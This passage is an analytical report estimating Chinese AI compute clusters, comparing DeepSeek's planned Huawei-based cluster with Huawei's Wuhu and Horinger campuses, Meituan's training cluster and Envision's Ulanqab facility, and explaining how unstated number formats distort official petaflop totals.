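Wuhu and Horinger would each have about twice the 8-bit compute of DeepSeek's cluster, which would also lose its lead in bandwidth among Huawei installations. The 256,000-card cluster that Xu said Huawei was already deploying and testing in September is also larger, at least by chip count. Xu didn't say where that cluster is, and Epoch's projection for Wuhu includes about 227,000 chips of the 950 generation, so the two might share some chips.

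If DeepSeek filled the rest of its site with 950DTs, for a full gigawatt of IT power, it would have 261,000 H100e, enough to pass both of Huawei's campuses.

### Clusters that nobody has listed

The word "known" in Bloomberg's claim matters because most of Huawei's chips are unaccounted for. Cottier and Bye cite Epoch's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. VNET Bayin, Horinger and Wuhu together hold about 290,000, or 32%. The rest could fill three more sites the size of VNET Bayin, though many of those chips are probably in smaller data centers.

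Epoch has searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites, VNET Bayin and Wuhu, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In Epoch's figures, Wuhu is behind Horinger today and slightly ahead only in the projections. But China is hard to survey. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 data centers there and note that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. The earlier worldwide dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity.

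New rival clusters could also appear before DeepSeek finishes its own. Chinese builders routinely complete a 100-megawatt data center in less than 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A site that is empty today could be running by mid-2028 if its owner could get the chips.

### Earlier clusters

None of the satellite estimates shows how many chips at a site work on one job. VNET Bayin's four buildings could contain a single cluster or a dozen. Companies' accounts of their own training runs are better evidence of this, and the chip counts in them are much smaller.

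| Date | Cluster | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer 2 | about 10,000 Nvidia A100s | 3,200 | Disclosed |
| December 2024 | Training of DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 2,000 | Disclosed |
| 2025 | One Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 910Cs | 290 | Product specification |
| June 2026 | Meituan's training cluster | more than 50,000 domestic chips | 9,500 to 19,000 | Chip count disclosed, model inferred |
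| July 2026 | DeepSeek's Huawei allocation | about 16,000 | 7,400 to 12,200 | From a leaked transcript |

DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose A100s have no FP8 mode, so the table uses their INT8 speed, as it does for the 910C. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same 8-bit speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report on the model. The planned cluster would have 36 times the peak FP8 compute of those H800s.

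The CloudMatrix 384 is much smaller than the rest, but it was the first step toward the SuperPoDs DeepSeek may now be buying. About 42 CloudMatrix 384s would hold the 16,000 chips in DeepSeek's reported allocation. The table's range for those chips assumes 950DTs at the low end and 910Cs at the high end. Liang mentioned the 950 series to investors, which supports the low end. With either chip, the reported order would multiply DeepSeek's stock of Huawei chips by about ten.

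Meituan's cluster is the largest in the table. The company disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. It didn't name the chip but said that each had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham points out that this rules out the 910C and the whole 950 series, so the chip is most likely the 64-gigabyte 910B or something similar. The table gives a range for H100e because the 910B has two possible ratings, 0.19 and 0.38.

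Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days and finds Meituan's account technically feasible. Meituan organized the machines into groups of up to 48, with fast links inside each group, and says this raised training throughput by about 30%. DeepSeek's cluster would have three times as many chips as Meituan's and about four to eight times the 8-bit compute. Using it to serve users should still be easier than Meituan's training run, because the chips wouldn't all have to work together.

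Other disclosed clusters are smaller. In April 2026, Alibaba and China Telecom announced a data center in southern China with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba launches data center with 10,000 of its own chips*.

### Official totals in petaflops

Chinese companies and local governments often announce computing capacity in petaflops (petaFLOP/s) without giving the number format. These totals can't be compared with the ones above until the format is known, because it can change the result by a factor of four.

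Envision, a Chinese green technology company, announced in August 2026 that it had completed the world's largest single-site AI computing facility in Ulanqab. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives its design capacity as one million petaflops and up to one million accelerators. One million petaflops is about 505,000 H100e if the format is FP8, about a million if it is BF16, and probably about 250,000 if it is FP4.

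FP8 is the most likely number format, because the total is then 1 petaFLOP/s per accelerator, the same as Huawei's roadmap figure for the Ascend 950. But the million accelerators are planned for the finished campus. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) reports that the first phase is 120 megawatts out of a planned 2 gigawatts. Epoch's estimate of 48,000 H100e is about a tenth of the design capacity and 3% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

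Regional totals are harder to interpret. *Envision Commissions World's Largest AI Data Center Building Using On-Site Renewables* quotes an official count of 291,000 petaflops for the "Horinger Data Center Cluster", of which 273,000 are for AI. The name refers to a planning region that includes parks in both Hohhot and Ulanqab, not to Huawei's campus. The article doesn't give the number format or date of the count.

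Epoch's estimates for VNET Bayin, Huawei Horinger and Envision Galaxy add up to about 498 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit formats, far more than the official 273 for the whole region. In 16-bit formats they add up to about 249, which would fit within the official total. The official count is therefore probably in a 16-bit format, unless it is out of date. DeepSeek's cluster would have 78 exaFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, which would increase the region's AI compute by about 28%. Comparing its 285 exaFLOP/s in FP4 with the official count would make it seem to double the region's compute.
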